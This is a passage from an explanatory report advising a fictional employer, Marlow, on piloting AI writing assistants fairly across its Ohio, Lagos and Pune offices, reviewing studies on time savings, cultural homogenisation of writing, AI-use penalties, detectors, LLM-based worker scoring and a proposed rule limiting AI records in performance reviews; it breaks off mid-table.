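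### Designing a pilot

Marlow should choose its outcomes before the pilot starts. An obvious one is the time it takes to write and send an email, including corrections. Graders who don't know who used the assistant should also score the finished emails, since a faster but worse email may be no benefit.

Measuring a single outcome can mislead. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which randomly chosen customer-service staff got an assistant that diagnoses a customer's problem and drafts a solution. Staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings, but the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

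The pilot also needs a comparison group, and a lottery is the best way to form one. Marlow could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the staff in each office in January and to the other half in April. Until April, the second group's work shows how the first group would probably have worked without the assistant. Drawing lots within each office lets Marlow compare Lagos staff who have the assistant with Lagos staff who don't, before it compares Lagos with Ohio. Everyone eventually gets the assistant, which should make the lottery easier to accept.

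Some people who get the assistant will not use it. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of having access separately from the effect of actual use. If nobody in the comparison group can use the tool, and access makes no difference to people who ignore it, the calculation is simple:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ share of people who use the tool

Suppose access to the assistant saves staff an average of 6 minutes a day in Ohio, where 80% use it, and 3 minutes in Lagos, where 40% do. The saving per user is 7.5 minutes in both offices, so Marlow should find out why so few people in Lagos use it. If 80% of the Lagos staff used it and the average saving was still 3 minutes, each user would save only 3.75 minutes. The assistant would then be less useful to users in Lagos than in Ohio, and encouraging more people to use it would not close the gap.

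Comparing benefits between groups takes many more people than measuring an average benefit, because each group's benefit has its own margin of error. Suppose the time people take to write a standard email has a standard deviation of 120 seconds, and Marlow wants an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant saves people in Lagos 30 seconds less than people in Ohio. If each person writes one email, the pilot needs about 500 people with the assistant and 500 without it in each office. That is 2,000 people, Marlow's entire staff, and Lagos has only 300. Detecting a difference of 100 seconds would take about 180 people in total. Marlow can detect smaller differences if everyone writes several emails with the assistant and several without, in random order, because differences in people's normal writing speed then cancel out.

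### Why volunteers make a poor comparison

Giving the assistant to whoever asks for it and comparing them with everyone else could overstate its benefits, although it would be easier. Volunteers probably like new software, write a lot and feel confident in the language the tool handles best, so they might have outperformed their colleagues anyway.

The same problem arises when managers choose who gets a tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large American software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Staff with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But those who got it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without it. When the researchers compared people with their own earlier results and allowed for experience and the time of year, they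 estimated a gain of 15%.

Volunteering can also hide a gap between groups. If nearly everyone in Ohio signs up but only the most fluent English writers in Pune do, the Pune results will look better than they would for a typical employee there. A company that can't hold a lottery should at least record everyone's results before the pilot and report how many people in each group volunteered.

### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

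Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether the same tool helps people in two countries equally. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had each lived in only one country, and gave a randomly chosen group writing suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks: writing about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and emailing a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. The suggestions were at most ten words long and appeared in grey when the writer paused.

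| | India, without AI | India, with AI | US, without AI | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted in a task | – | 25% | – | 19% |
| Share of final text from AI | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Tasks with an edited suggestion | – | 63.5% | – | 59.4% |

The suggestions saved Indian participants 99 seconds per task and American participants 71 seconds. The 28-second difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 30 seconds more saved by Americans to 85 seconds more saved by Indians. The time savings alone show no sign that the tool served Indians worse.

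Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians gained less from each suggestion they accepted. Both results can be true. Suppose an Indian writer saves 90 seconds by accepting nine suggestions, and an American saves 70 seconds by accepting five. The Indian writer saves more time overall, but only 10 seconds per suggestion, compared with 14 for the American.

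The model's first suggestions plausibly explain such a difference. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. For a public figure, it never matched the person an Indian participant finally wrote about. Indian writers therefore often had to type more before getting a useful suggestion, or accept a poor one and change it.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Agarwal and colleagues divided each person's writing speed, in words per second, by the number of suggestions that person accepted, leaving out tasks with more than seven accepted suggestions. Because the speed includes words typed by hand, people who accept more suggestions tend to get lower scores. If two people both write 0.4 words per second and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, even if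 the suggestions saved neither of them any time. Subtracting the speed of similar people writing without AI before dividing would be fairer.

The figures on editing are also uncertain. The researchers report the 4-point gap as highly significant, but they treated 100 random resamplings of the same tasks as 100 separate observations. With 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, the margin of error is about 12 points. Marlow could time the editing directly in its own pilot.

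### Indian writing drifts toward American style

The suggestions also changed what people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues used software to score how similar the texts were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had shifted more, they compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. Indians who used AI wrote more like Americans who didn't, while Americans who used AI shifted only about half as much toward the Indians' natural style.

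They also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which is not much better than guessing. People don't need to mention pizza or Christmas when asking for leave, so the AI must have affected the style of the emails as well as their subject matter. Better grammar does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because the number of errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

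Some of the changes are easy to see in what participants wrote about Diwali. One who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that could describe almost any festival.

The size of the drift is uncertain. The similarity scores compare thousands of pairs of texts, and the statistical tests treat these pairs as independent even though only 118 people wrote the texts. The email result comes from 53 emails written without AI and 65 written with it. Nobody graded the texts, so the study can't show whether the emails became better or worse.

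Whether the assistant's emails benefit a company depends on who reads them. An American manager may find a leave request easier to read if it follows American conventions, while a senior engineer in Pune may find the same email abrupt. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a direct, informal tone can cause friction where people expect formality as a sign of respect. Marlow could ask readers in both offices to compare emails written with and without the assistant, without telling them which is which. It should also ask the writers for their views, because some may dislike sounding like head office even if readers there approve.

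### Whether writers feel the text is theirs

A tool can save people time and still leave them feeling that someone else did the writing. For *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues asked 738 people in the United States to write an email requesting a promotion. One group wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-4, which the researchers told to sound either self-assured or hesitant. The researchers expected the self-assured style to suit men better than women and non-binary people.

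People with either assistant wrote emails about two-thirds longer than those who wrote alone, and finished a minute sooner on average. The self-assured assistant supplied 55% of its users' text, and the hesitant one supplied 45%. The table shows how many people reported "a lot" or "a great deal" of control or ownership.

| | Hesitant, men | Hesitant, women and non-binary people | Self-assured, men | Self-assured, women and non-binary people |
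|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control while writing | 61% | 61% | 48% | 49% |
| Control over the final email | 73% | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| Feeling that the email was theirs | 56% | 54% | 41% | 44% |

The hesitant assistant gave people more control and a stronger sense of ownership. One sentence in the paper states the opposite about ownership, but the paper's table, figures and conclusions all support this result. Neither the assistant's style nor the writer's gender significantly affected whether people felt the assistant was made for people like them, and the two styles did not affect men and women differently.

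A further, exploratory analysis by Kadoma and colleagues did find a gender difference. People who felt the assistant suited them kept their sense of control even when they accepted a lot of its text. The link between feeling that the assistant suited them and feeling in control was stronger for women and non-binary people than for men. But participants answered all these questions after writing, so feeling in control may have made them feel that the assistant suited them, rather than the other way round.

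Self-assured suggestions seem a better fit for a promotion request, and people used more of them, but the resulting emails felt less like their own. The study did not test which emails would have won a promotion. Measuring only time and length would have shown no difference between the two assistants, so Marlow should also ask users a few questions about control and ownership.

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) looked for such experiences among Black Americans. They interviewed 13 people aged 18 to 44, watched them write a message to a friend in Google Docs, and had ChatGPT continue it in the same voice. Several participants said they had seen their own names or other Black people's names underlined as spelling mistakes. One said this made her self-conscious, and another concluded that such tools weren't "built for us". Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's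 imitation of African American English. One gave it an "A for effort", while another compared it to dialogue in films from the 1970s and found it close to disrespectful.

Many of the same people valued the tools at work for making their emails sound more professional. One said that automatic corrections helped her parents, whose first language is not English, deal with suppliers. A correction can therefore help someone who is unsure of standard English and annoy someone who chose a different word on purpose.

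The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because they covered only thirteen people, recruited through the lead researcher's contacts and university channels. A message full of gossip is also unlike an office email. The interviews are more useful for deciding what to check. For example, Marlow could spend an afternoon pasting the names of all its staff into the assistant's editor and comparing how many names from each office it marks as errors.

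### Evidence that AI narrows gaps

The customer-support study had more hopeful results. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and staff could use, edit or ignore them. Productivity rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of staff and did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth. New staff with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The assistant was trained mainly on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best performers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it passed the best performers' methods on to everyone else.

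Most of the staff worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. The researchers had another language model rate how easy the staff's English was to understand and how closely it resembled that of a native speaker of American English. Both ratings rose, more in the Philippines than in the United States. Customers also became more polite, and about a quarter fewer asked to speak to a manager.

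The rating for native English rises with the same kind of change that Agarwal and colleagues regard as a loss. For example, Filipino staff often tell customers to have a blessed day, which is correct English but unusual in an American support chat, so dropping the phrase would raise the score. Raising the score this way is probably helpful when every customer is American, but it would be a strange goal when Ngozi writes to a customer in Kano.

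Skill is also not a characteristic that discrimination law protects. An assistant could narrow the gap between weak and strong writers in every office and still help everyone in Ohio more than anyone in Lagos, so Marlow would need to report results by office and first language as well as by skill.

Gaps can also narrow because the best performers get worse. In the customer-support study, the most skilled staff resolved slightly fewer of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. At Alibaba, the top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these staff took longer to reply late in a chat when they used the assistant, perhaps because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once. An employer could let such staff turn the suggestions off.

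Higher productivity doesn't necessarily benefit the worker either. Performance bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of pay at the software company, and managers thought the assistant had probably increased these bonuses. But they said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. The company would then keep the extra output, while staff would have to work at the new pace to earn the same bonus. Marlow should therefore record what happens to the time people save, for instance whether they go home earlier or get more work.

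### Government trials of Copilot

Two governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on a large scale. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 British public employees from September to December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*.

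The UK's Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Copilot licences for three months and wanted to identify groups that might benefit more than others (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Neurodivergent staff, such as those with ADHD, autism or dyslexia, were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues and more likely to recommend it. However, most of the licences went to volunteers, and only about 300 users agreed to let the department analyse their data. The department also found no firm evidence that the time people saved made them more productive.

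Comments from individual staff help explain the higher satisfaction. Dataconomy's *UK study finds Microsoft 365 Copilot especially valuable for neurodiverse employees* (2025) quotes a worker with ADHD who said Copilot "leveled the playing field". A dyslexic worker found it far more useful than traditional assistive software, partly because it was built into familiar programs. Staff with hearing disabilities said meeting transcripts made them less tired and helped them recall what people had said.

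The Australian Government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot distributed nearly 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. The *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* concluded that the tool could make work more accessible for neurodivergent and disabled staff and for staff from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, many of whom are not native English speakers. It also raised concerns that the output favoured Western norms and misspelled words from First Nations languages.

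These findings come mostly from what people said about their own work. The Australian Government's *Methodological limitations* page warns that participants may have over- or underestimated the benefits. If one group is more enthusiastic or polite in surveys, its benefit will look larger than it is. Still, self-reports are good evidence of some things, such as whether someone feels less tired after a meeting.

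A tool that especially helps disabled staff can also harm them more when it fails. A deaf engineer may be able to follow a meeting with the Lagos office only through the transcript. Marlow will have too few people in this position for a statistical comparison. It could ask volunteers to alternate weeks with and without the assistant and keep a short diary, but it should not take the tool away from anyone who relies on it as an accommodation.

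### Gaps in use by gender and country

Women were slower than men to start using generative AI. Otis and colleagues combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and reported in 2024 that women used it less in nearly every region, sector and occupation. The gap among ChatGPT users has since closed. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues classified users by first name and found that typically female names made up 37% of the names they could classify in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

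Use of generative AI still varied widely between countries in 2025. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of the year 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used it, compared with 14.1% in the global South. In September 2025 Anthropic published an index of how much each country uses its Claude models. A country scores 1 if its use is as high as expected for the size of its working-age population. The United States scored about 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. AI use has grown quickly since then, so all these figures have probably changed.

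They also describe whole populations, most of whom have no employer that pays for an assistant. A low score for Nigeria may reflect the price of a subscription, poor internet connections or the share of people in office jobs. None of these would necessarily affect an engineer in Marlow's Lagos office who has a licence. ChatGPT's figures include private use too, so they can't show whether women and men use AI equally at work.

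Support from employers may also matter. For *Empower AI Workers (EAIW)*, Ema, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) interviewed workers in Latin America, Japan and the United States. The Latin American workers had mostly taught themselves to use AI, while managers in Japan and the United States often encouraged or required its use. But most of the Latin American workers were freelancers or worked for small organisations, whereas many of the US workers worked for larger ones, so the difference may be due more to the kind of employer than to the region.

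Even inside one company, neither a gap in use nor equal use proves whether a tool is fair. People may avoid an assistant because it handles their language badly, because nobody trained them, because they fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, or because they don't need it. In the writing experiment, the Indian participants used more of the AI's text than the Americans did, possibly because they had to accept more suggestions to get the same benefit. People may also use a tool they dislike because, as Kadoma notes, not using it can look like a lack of competence.

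Marlow should compare people who do the same job and have had the same training. If 80% of its engineers in Ohio and 45% of those in Lagos use the assistant every week, Marlow should interview some of the Lagos engineers who tried it and stopped. If they say the assistant keeps rewriting their English, Marlow has found a quality problem to test. If they say they write faster without it, a campaign to raise usage in Lagos to 80% would waste their time.

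## Checking how AI-assisted work is judged

Camila can write to a supplier in 8 minutes with the assistant instead of 20, but using it could still put her at a disadvantage. Her manager might think less of an email that looks AI-written, or might search the assistant's records for evidence when reviewing her performance. Both could happen even if every draft was excellent, so Marlow also has to check how people judge AI-assisted work and how they use the assistant's records.

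### Suspicion of AI use

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) defines "perceptual harms" as unequal treatment of social groups that arises because people appear to have used AI, whether or not they did. The researchers looked for these harms in three online experiments, on gender, race and nationality.

Participants in the United States reviewed profiles of fictional freelance marketing writers. Each profile had a name, an AI-generated photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them look more like AI writing by making three sentences wordier and replacing common words with rare ones. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Every participant saw four profiles, one for each combination of group and writing style. The researchers mentioned that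 the freelancers might have used AI, then asked whether AI had generated the text, how good it was, and how likely the participant would be to hire the writer.

| Experiment | Participants | Texts that participants thought were AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, White American 35.1% |

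The difference by race could easily be due to chance. The difference by gender appeared only in the altered texts, perhaps because participants expected men to be keener on technology. They may also have expected the East Asian writers to be keener on technology, or to need help with English. The nationality result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. The estimated gap hardly changed, at about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, but it became less precise.

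Participants who suspected AI use gave much lower ratings for every group. Those who were sure a person had written the text put their likelihood of hiring the writer at 70 to 80 out of 100, while those who were sure AI had written it put it at about 40. Quality ratings were also lower. Kadoma and colleagues found no significant difference in this penalty by gender, race or nationality.

Unequal suspicion therefore had little effect on these groups' average hiring likelihood. Men were rated about 0.1 points higher than women on the five-point suspicion scale, and each point was associated with a drop of about 8 points in hiring likelihood, so the extra suspicion would lower men's hiring likelihood by less than one point out of 100. The drop could be much larger for an individual who attracts strong suspicion.

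The researchers randomly assigned the names and writing styles, but not the suspicion. Someone who finds a press release dull may suspect AI for that reason, so suspicion may not have caused the whole drop. Each group also had only two names, and none of the names were Indian or Nigerian.

At Marlow, vocabulary may matter more than names. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham suggested that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and many Nigerians replied that the word was normal in their formal English. If readers in Ohio treat formal words as evidence of AI, staff in Lagos could be suspected of using it for emails they wrote themselves.

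### AI detectors

Software that claims to detect AI writing once made this problem worse. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. The software could therefore flag writers for using plain words, even if they had avoided the rare words that can make human readers suspect AI.

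The best detectors are now far more accurate than earlier ones. In a 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago, the best of three commercial products flagged fewer than 1% of human-written passages as AI-written, while an older open-source detector did much worse. But products differ, and in 2026 Kadoma still described detectors as unreliable and more likely to misclassify the work of non-native writers. A low overall error rate doesn't show that a detector works equally well on emails from Lagos and Ohio. Marlow could check by running it on emails each office sent before ChatGPT existed.

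If the 300 people in the Lagos office each wrote 20 emails a week without AI, even a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 60 emails every week. Marlow would gain little from a perfect detector, since it bought the assistant for its staff to use.

### When colleagues know that someone used AI

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code. Some were told that another engineer had written it with AI, and others that the engineer had written it without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

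Çıtak (2025) gives the figures behind this result in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. On an 11-point scale, the average competence rating fell from 6.80 without AI to 6.18 with it. It fell by 0.83 points when the supposed author was a woman and by 0.41 when it was a man. Reviewers rated the engineer as less competent even though their rating of the code hardly changed (7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it).

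The evidence for an overall penalty is stronger than the evidence that the penalty is larger for women. Women's ratings fell by 0.42 points more than men's, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error for that difference at about 0.5 points. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai says that men's ratings did not fall at all, which conflicts with the 0.41-point drop for men.

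Reviewers who already used the company's AI coding tool imposed no significant penalty. Non-users took off 0.90 points on average, and male non-users took off 1.79 points when the author was a woman.

The penalty for disclosing AI use may fade as more people use AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that disclosing AI use did not bias code review in a setting where using AI was normal, although the author's seniority did. However, the same paper describes thirteen earlier experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even when they had used it only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

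Fortune (2026) describes a résumé test with a similar gender difference. Reviewers read the same résumé under the name Emily or James, knowing that AI had helped write it. They were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her ability. Readers in Kadoma's experiment suspected men of using AI more often, but in the résumé test, known use counted more against the woman. Marlow should therefore measure suspicion of AI use and the penalty for known use separately.

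People may also penalise reliance on AI when they have better information about someone's work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 real people after seeing how accurate each had been and how often each had followed AI recommendations. The researcher paid them to predict who would get the most answers right in a second job. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a person's rank more than one more wrong answer did.

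Fear of being judged may keep some people from using a tool that would help them. In a survey of 919 engineers reported by Çıtak, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty used the coding tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But few expected a large penalty. On a seven-point scale, the average expected penalty was 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men. This small difference could explain only part of the gap in actual use between men (43%) and women (31%) after a year.

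### Whether staff should have to disclose AI use

A rule that staff must label AI-assisted work could expose them to this penalty. In an experiment by Atlassian, which sells collaboration software, nearly 1,000 American office workers judged a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if that person disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Some people respond by hiding their AI use, as *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) describes among freelancers, so a labelling rule would mainly penalise those who obey it.

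Gai advises against forced disclosure for this reason. In the same HR Reporter article, Laura McDonough of Canada's Future Skills Centre argues that transparency still matters while there is little guidance on using AI.

Marlow could largely address both concerns with a general notice to everyone that any email or document may involve the assistant and that the sender is responsible for the content. Such a notice would reveal nothing about any individual. Specific labels would still make sense where readers need to take extra care, such as on a machine translation that nobody has checked.

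Marlow can also test its own managers. It could show them identical documents, randomly varying the author's name and whether there is a note that the author used the assistant. If 200 managers each rated one document, and their ratings varied about as much as the engineers' did, the test would detect a penalty of 0.62 points only about six times in ten. Each manager should therefore rate several different documents.

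### When a model scores the workers

Contact centres already use language models to assess staff. Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls, whereas a model can check them all. It reads the transcript, answers questions such as "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?", and writes coaching notes.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts and 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells contact-centre software. They changed one detail at a time, such as the worker's name, a few words of the worker's speech, or background information placed above the transcript. Human reviewers and another model checked that the changes to the conversation preserved its meaning.

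One of their two measures is the counterfactual flip rate:

flip rate = pairs in which the yes-or-no answer changes ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model credits Michael with acknowledging the customer's concern, but does not credit Priya when her name replaces his on the same call. That pair counts as a flip, and if 7 of 100 pairs flip, the flip rate is 7%.

The other measure is the mean absolute score difference, which ignores whether a score rises or falls:

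mean difference = sum of the differences in score, ignoring plus and minus signs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose three calls score 80, 65 and 90 under Michael's name and 74, 71 and 90 under Priya's. The scores differ by 6, 6 and 0 points, an average of 4.

Michael and Priya have the same average score in this example. Both measures show how inconsistent a model is, but not whether it favours one group. To find that out, Marlow would have to subtract the changes in one direction from those in the other, as OpenAI did for stereotypes.

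Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall flip rate, at 5.4%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, had the highest, at 13.0%. The table shows averages across all the models. The improvement score, from 0 to 100, comes with the model's notes on what the worker should do better.

| What changed | Flip rate | Mean difference in improvement score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| Formality of the worker's speech | 7.1% | 3.8 |
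| Ethnicity, by name and a few words | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Religion, by name and a few words | 9.2% | 5.4 |
| Information about the customer | 9.6% | 7.1 |
| The worker's past scores | 9.0% | 14.9 |
| Past coaching notes | 16.4% | 25.6 |

Changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity or religion flipped about 6% of answers. Adding words such as "gracias" or "Inshallah" raised this to more than 9%, so a test that swaps only names would have missed part of the effect.

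Past coaching notes had by far the largest effect. A human coach might reasonably look for a problem that earlier notes mention, but whether a worker greeted the customer on today's call doesn't depend on last month's feedback. A worker with one bad review could keep getting bad reviews partly because of the first.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also gave each model the same transcript several times to see how often its answers changed. Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed 1.3% of the time, well below its flip rate. DeepSeek-R1's answers changed 9.0% of the time, so random variation could account for most of its 10.9% flip rate.

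This comparison doesn't fully separate bias from oversensitivity. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answers to an identical transcript, but 10.6% of its answers flipped when a detail changed. A model might react that way to any small edit, even one that implied nothing about the worker. Irrelevant details, such as the weather or the time of the call, changed the average improvement score by 6.9 points, about twice as much as gender did. A better baseline would replace one man's name with another from the same ethnic group.

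More accurate models were not necessarily more consistent. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 83% of answers and had a flip rate of 8.5%, while a version of GPT-5 mini agreed on 81% and had a flip rate of 6.3%. When the researchers told eight models to be fair, the flip rate fell in seven, by at most 4.2 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but an employer would need to see them pass the same test.

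A flip rate of 7% is a lot for one person, because with 30 questions per call, about two answers would change over a detail that should not matter. Random flips would mostly cancel out over many calls, but flips that favour one group would not. The study also took the transcripts as given. If speech recognition drops the greeting from a Lagos worker's call, even a perfectly consistent model will mark it as missing.

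Workers may also behave differently when a model assesses them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people who expected an AI assessment pasted text into their answers twice as often as those who expected a human one, which suggests they used more outside help. An employer that introduces AI scoring might therefore be measuring the quality of workers' outside help.

### Unequal explanations

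Two workers can receive the same rating but different explanations. One might read, "You led two successful projects, and you now need experience managing a budget." The other might read, "Solid performance this year." The first worker knows what to do next, and could challenge the rating if the facts were wrong.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether such differences depend on who the person is. Five models had to explain a given decision about hiring, medical urgency, credit or legal risk in each of 80 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the detail indicating the person's identity, usually a name. The study did not cover performance reviews.

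On average, the two explanations differed by 30 words in length and two school grades in reading difficulty. The median difference in length was only 13.5 words, so a few very unequal pairs raised the average. The average difference in length also varied by model and was 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B.

Veldanda reports extremely strong statistical evidence for these disparities, but the main test shows very little. It checks whether the typical difference is greater than zero, again ignoring direction. Two explanations of the same decision will nearly always differ by a few words, so almost any pair of names would pass. The test needs to compare these differences with those between names from the same group. Veldanda did examine direction separately and reports that different groups were at a disadvantage in different ways.

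The study also measured how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. An explanation that hardly changes is probably too vague to tell the person much. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision equally well, reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 78% to 95%. These instructions had no significant effect on differences in style, such as length and tone.

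If Marlow ever let managers use AI to explain ratings, it could show staff pairs of explanations without names and ask which one would help them more. In some pairs, both explanations should come from the same group, as a baseline.

### How a meeting summary becomes evidence

Marlow doesn't plan to score its staff with AI, but its assistant could still influence their reviews. Suppose the action list wrongly records that Ngozi promised to ship the Kano order by the 13th, nobody corrects it, and the order ships on the 16th. In December her manager asks the assistant, "What did Ngozi commit to this year, and what was late?" The assistant finds the action list and an email confirming the shipping date, and reports a missed deadline. The manager then writes in Ngozi's review that she needs to be more reliable.

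Nobody asked for a rating, the manager wrote the sentence without help, and the assistant's answer cited a real company document. By December, Ngozi may not remember the meeting, and she can't prove what she said if Marlow has deleted the recording.

Accurate records can also mislead if they contain more about some people than others. In the invented test of meeting summaries, the assistant correctly reported 75% of American remarks and 60% of Lagos remarks. If an American engineer and a Lagos engineer each make 40 important remarks in a year, the summaries will correctly report 30 of the American's and 24 of the Lagos engineer's. A manager who relies on the summaries will think the American contributed 25% more.

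A chat search is selective in another way. If a manager asks for examples of Ngozi disagreeing with colleagues, the assistant may find six genuine messages. The results won't include the two hundred messages in which she agreed, or the disagreements that a colleague in Ohio settled in person over lunch. The search may also miss messages in Yoruba.

Managers could also use records of AI use as evidence when judging workers. One manager may see heavy use as dependence, and another may see light use as resistance to new technology. Dencik and colleagues find that employers experiment with AI management most in insecure jobs, such as care and platform work, where women and young people are overrepresented. At Marlow, the first people affected might be temporary staff on the customer-support desk, who are the least able to object.

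### What a use restriction has to say

A ban on AI ratings would not have protected Ngozi, because her manager asked only for a list of facts. A restriction has to cover the records and the purpose as well as the kind of request. The purpose also matters because it can change which laws apply. Marlow's restriction might read as follows.

1. This rule covers performance reviews, pay, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the choice of people for projects.
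2. For these purposes, nobody may use AI-generated transcripts, summaries or action lists, the assistant's answers about a person, or records of how much someone uses the assistant.
3. Nobody may ask the assistant to rate, rank, compare or describe colleagues' performance or attitude, or to collect examples of their behaviour for these purposes.
4. Managers may have the assistant correct the grammar of a review they wrote themselves. They must reject any change that adds or strengthens a judgement.
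5. Every factual claim in a review must rest on something the manager witnessed or on an original document. The worker may see the evidence and dispute it before the review is final.
6. Workers may use the assistant to list their own achievements. Managers must give equal weight to achievements that the assistant's records leave out.
7. The head of human resources may allow a search to investigate a specific allegation of serious misconduct. The investigator must check the original recording or message.
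8. If a review breaks this rule, another manager writes a new one without the excluded material.

Clause 3 is necessary even with clause 5, because six genuine messages can still give a false impression. Clause 6 allows a use that helps people who find it hard to promote themselves. However, this use would favour staff in Ohio if managers counted only what the assistant could find.

The restriction would be hard to enforce through policy alone, since a manager can read a summary in March and remember it in December. Marlow can at least keep usage records away from managers and ask the provider to block requests for assessments of named people. It should then test the block with many wordings, because the assistant might refuse to say who contributed least to the Kano order but answer "Whom should I thank for the Kano order?" with a list that leaves out Ngozi.

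## Correcting unequal results and testing again after release

Marlow's rule on performance reviews keeps a wrong action list from counting against Ngozi, but it doesn't correct the list. Marlow can make some corrections itself, such as adding "Kano" to the place names the software is set up to recognize. Only the provider can retrain a speech model that makes errors in transcribing Nigerian English.

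### What an employer can change

A custom vocabulary is a list of names and terms that speakers are likely to use, such as colleagues' names and part numbers. It helps most when a group's errors are concentrated in those words. In the earlier design review example, technical terms raised the Lagos error rate to 16.8%. If a vocabulary halved the errors on those terms, the rate would fall to 10.8%, which is within Marlow's 12% limit. The American rate would also fall, from 8.2% to 6.2%. The gap would then be 4.6 points, so the tool would still fail the 3-point maximum.

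A long list can also cause new errors, such as writing "Kano" when somebody says "corner". Marlow should transcribe the same recordings with and without the list and count both kinds of mistake.

Some products let an administrator choose the model for a task or language, and this choice can make a large difference to fairness. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) had nine models advise Indian technology workers on salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. They grouped 39,150 requests into sets, and the requests in each set differed only in one stated fact about a person, such as caste, religion, gender, disability or living in a village. Half were in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The researchers measured the gap between two answers by dividing the difference by the average of the two, so suggesting 1.0 million rupees to one person and 1.2 million to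 another is a gap of 18%. The table shows the average gap for six of the models.

| Model | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.0% | 26.9% |
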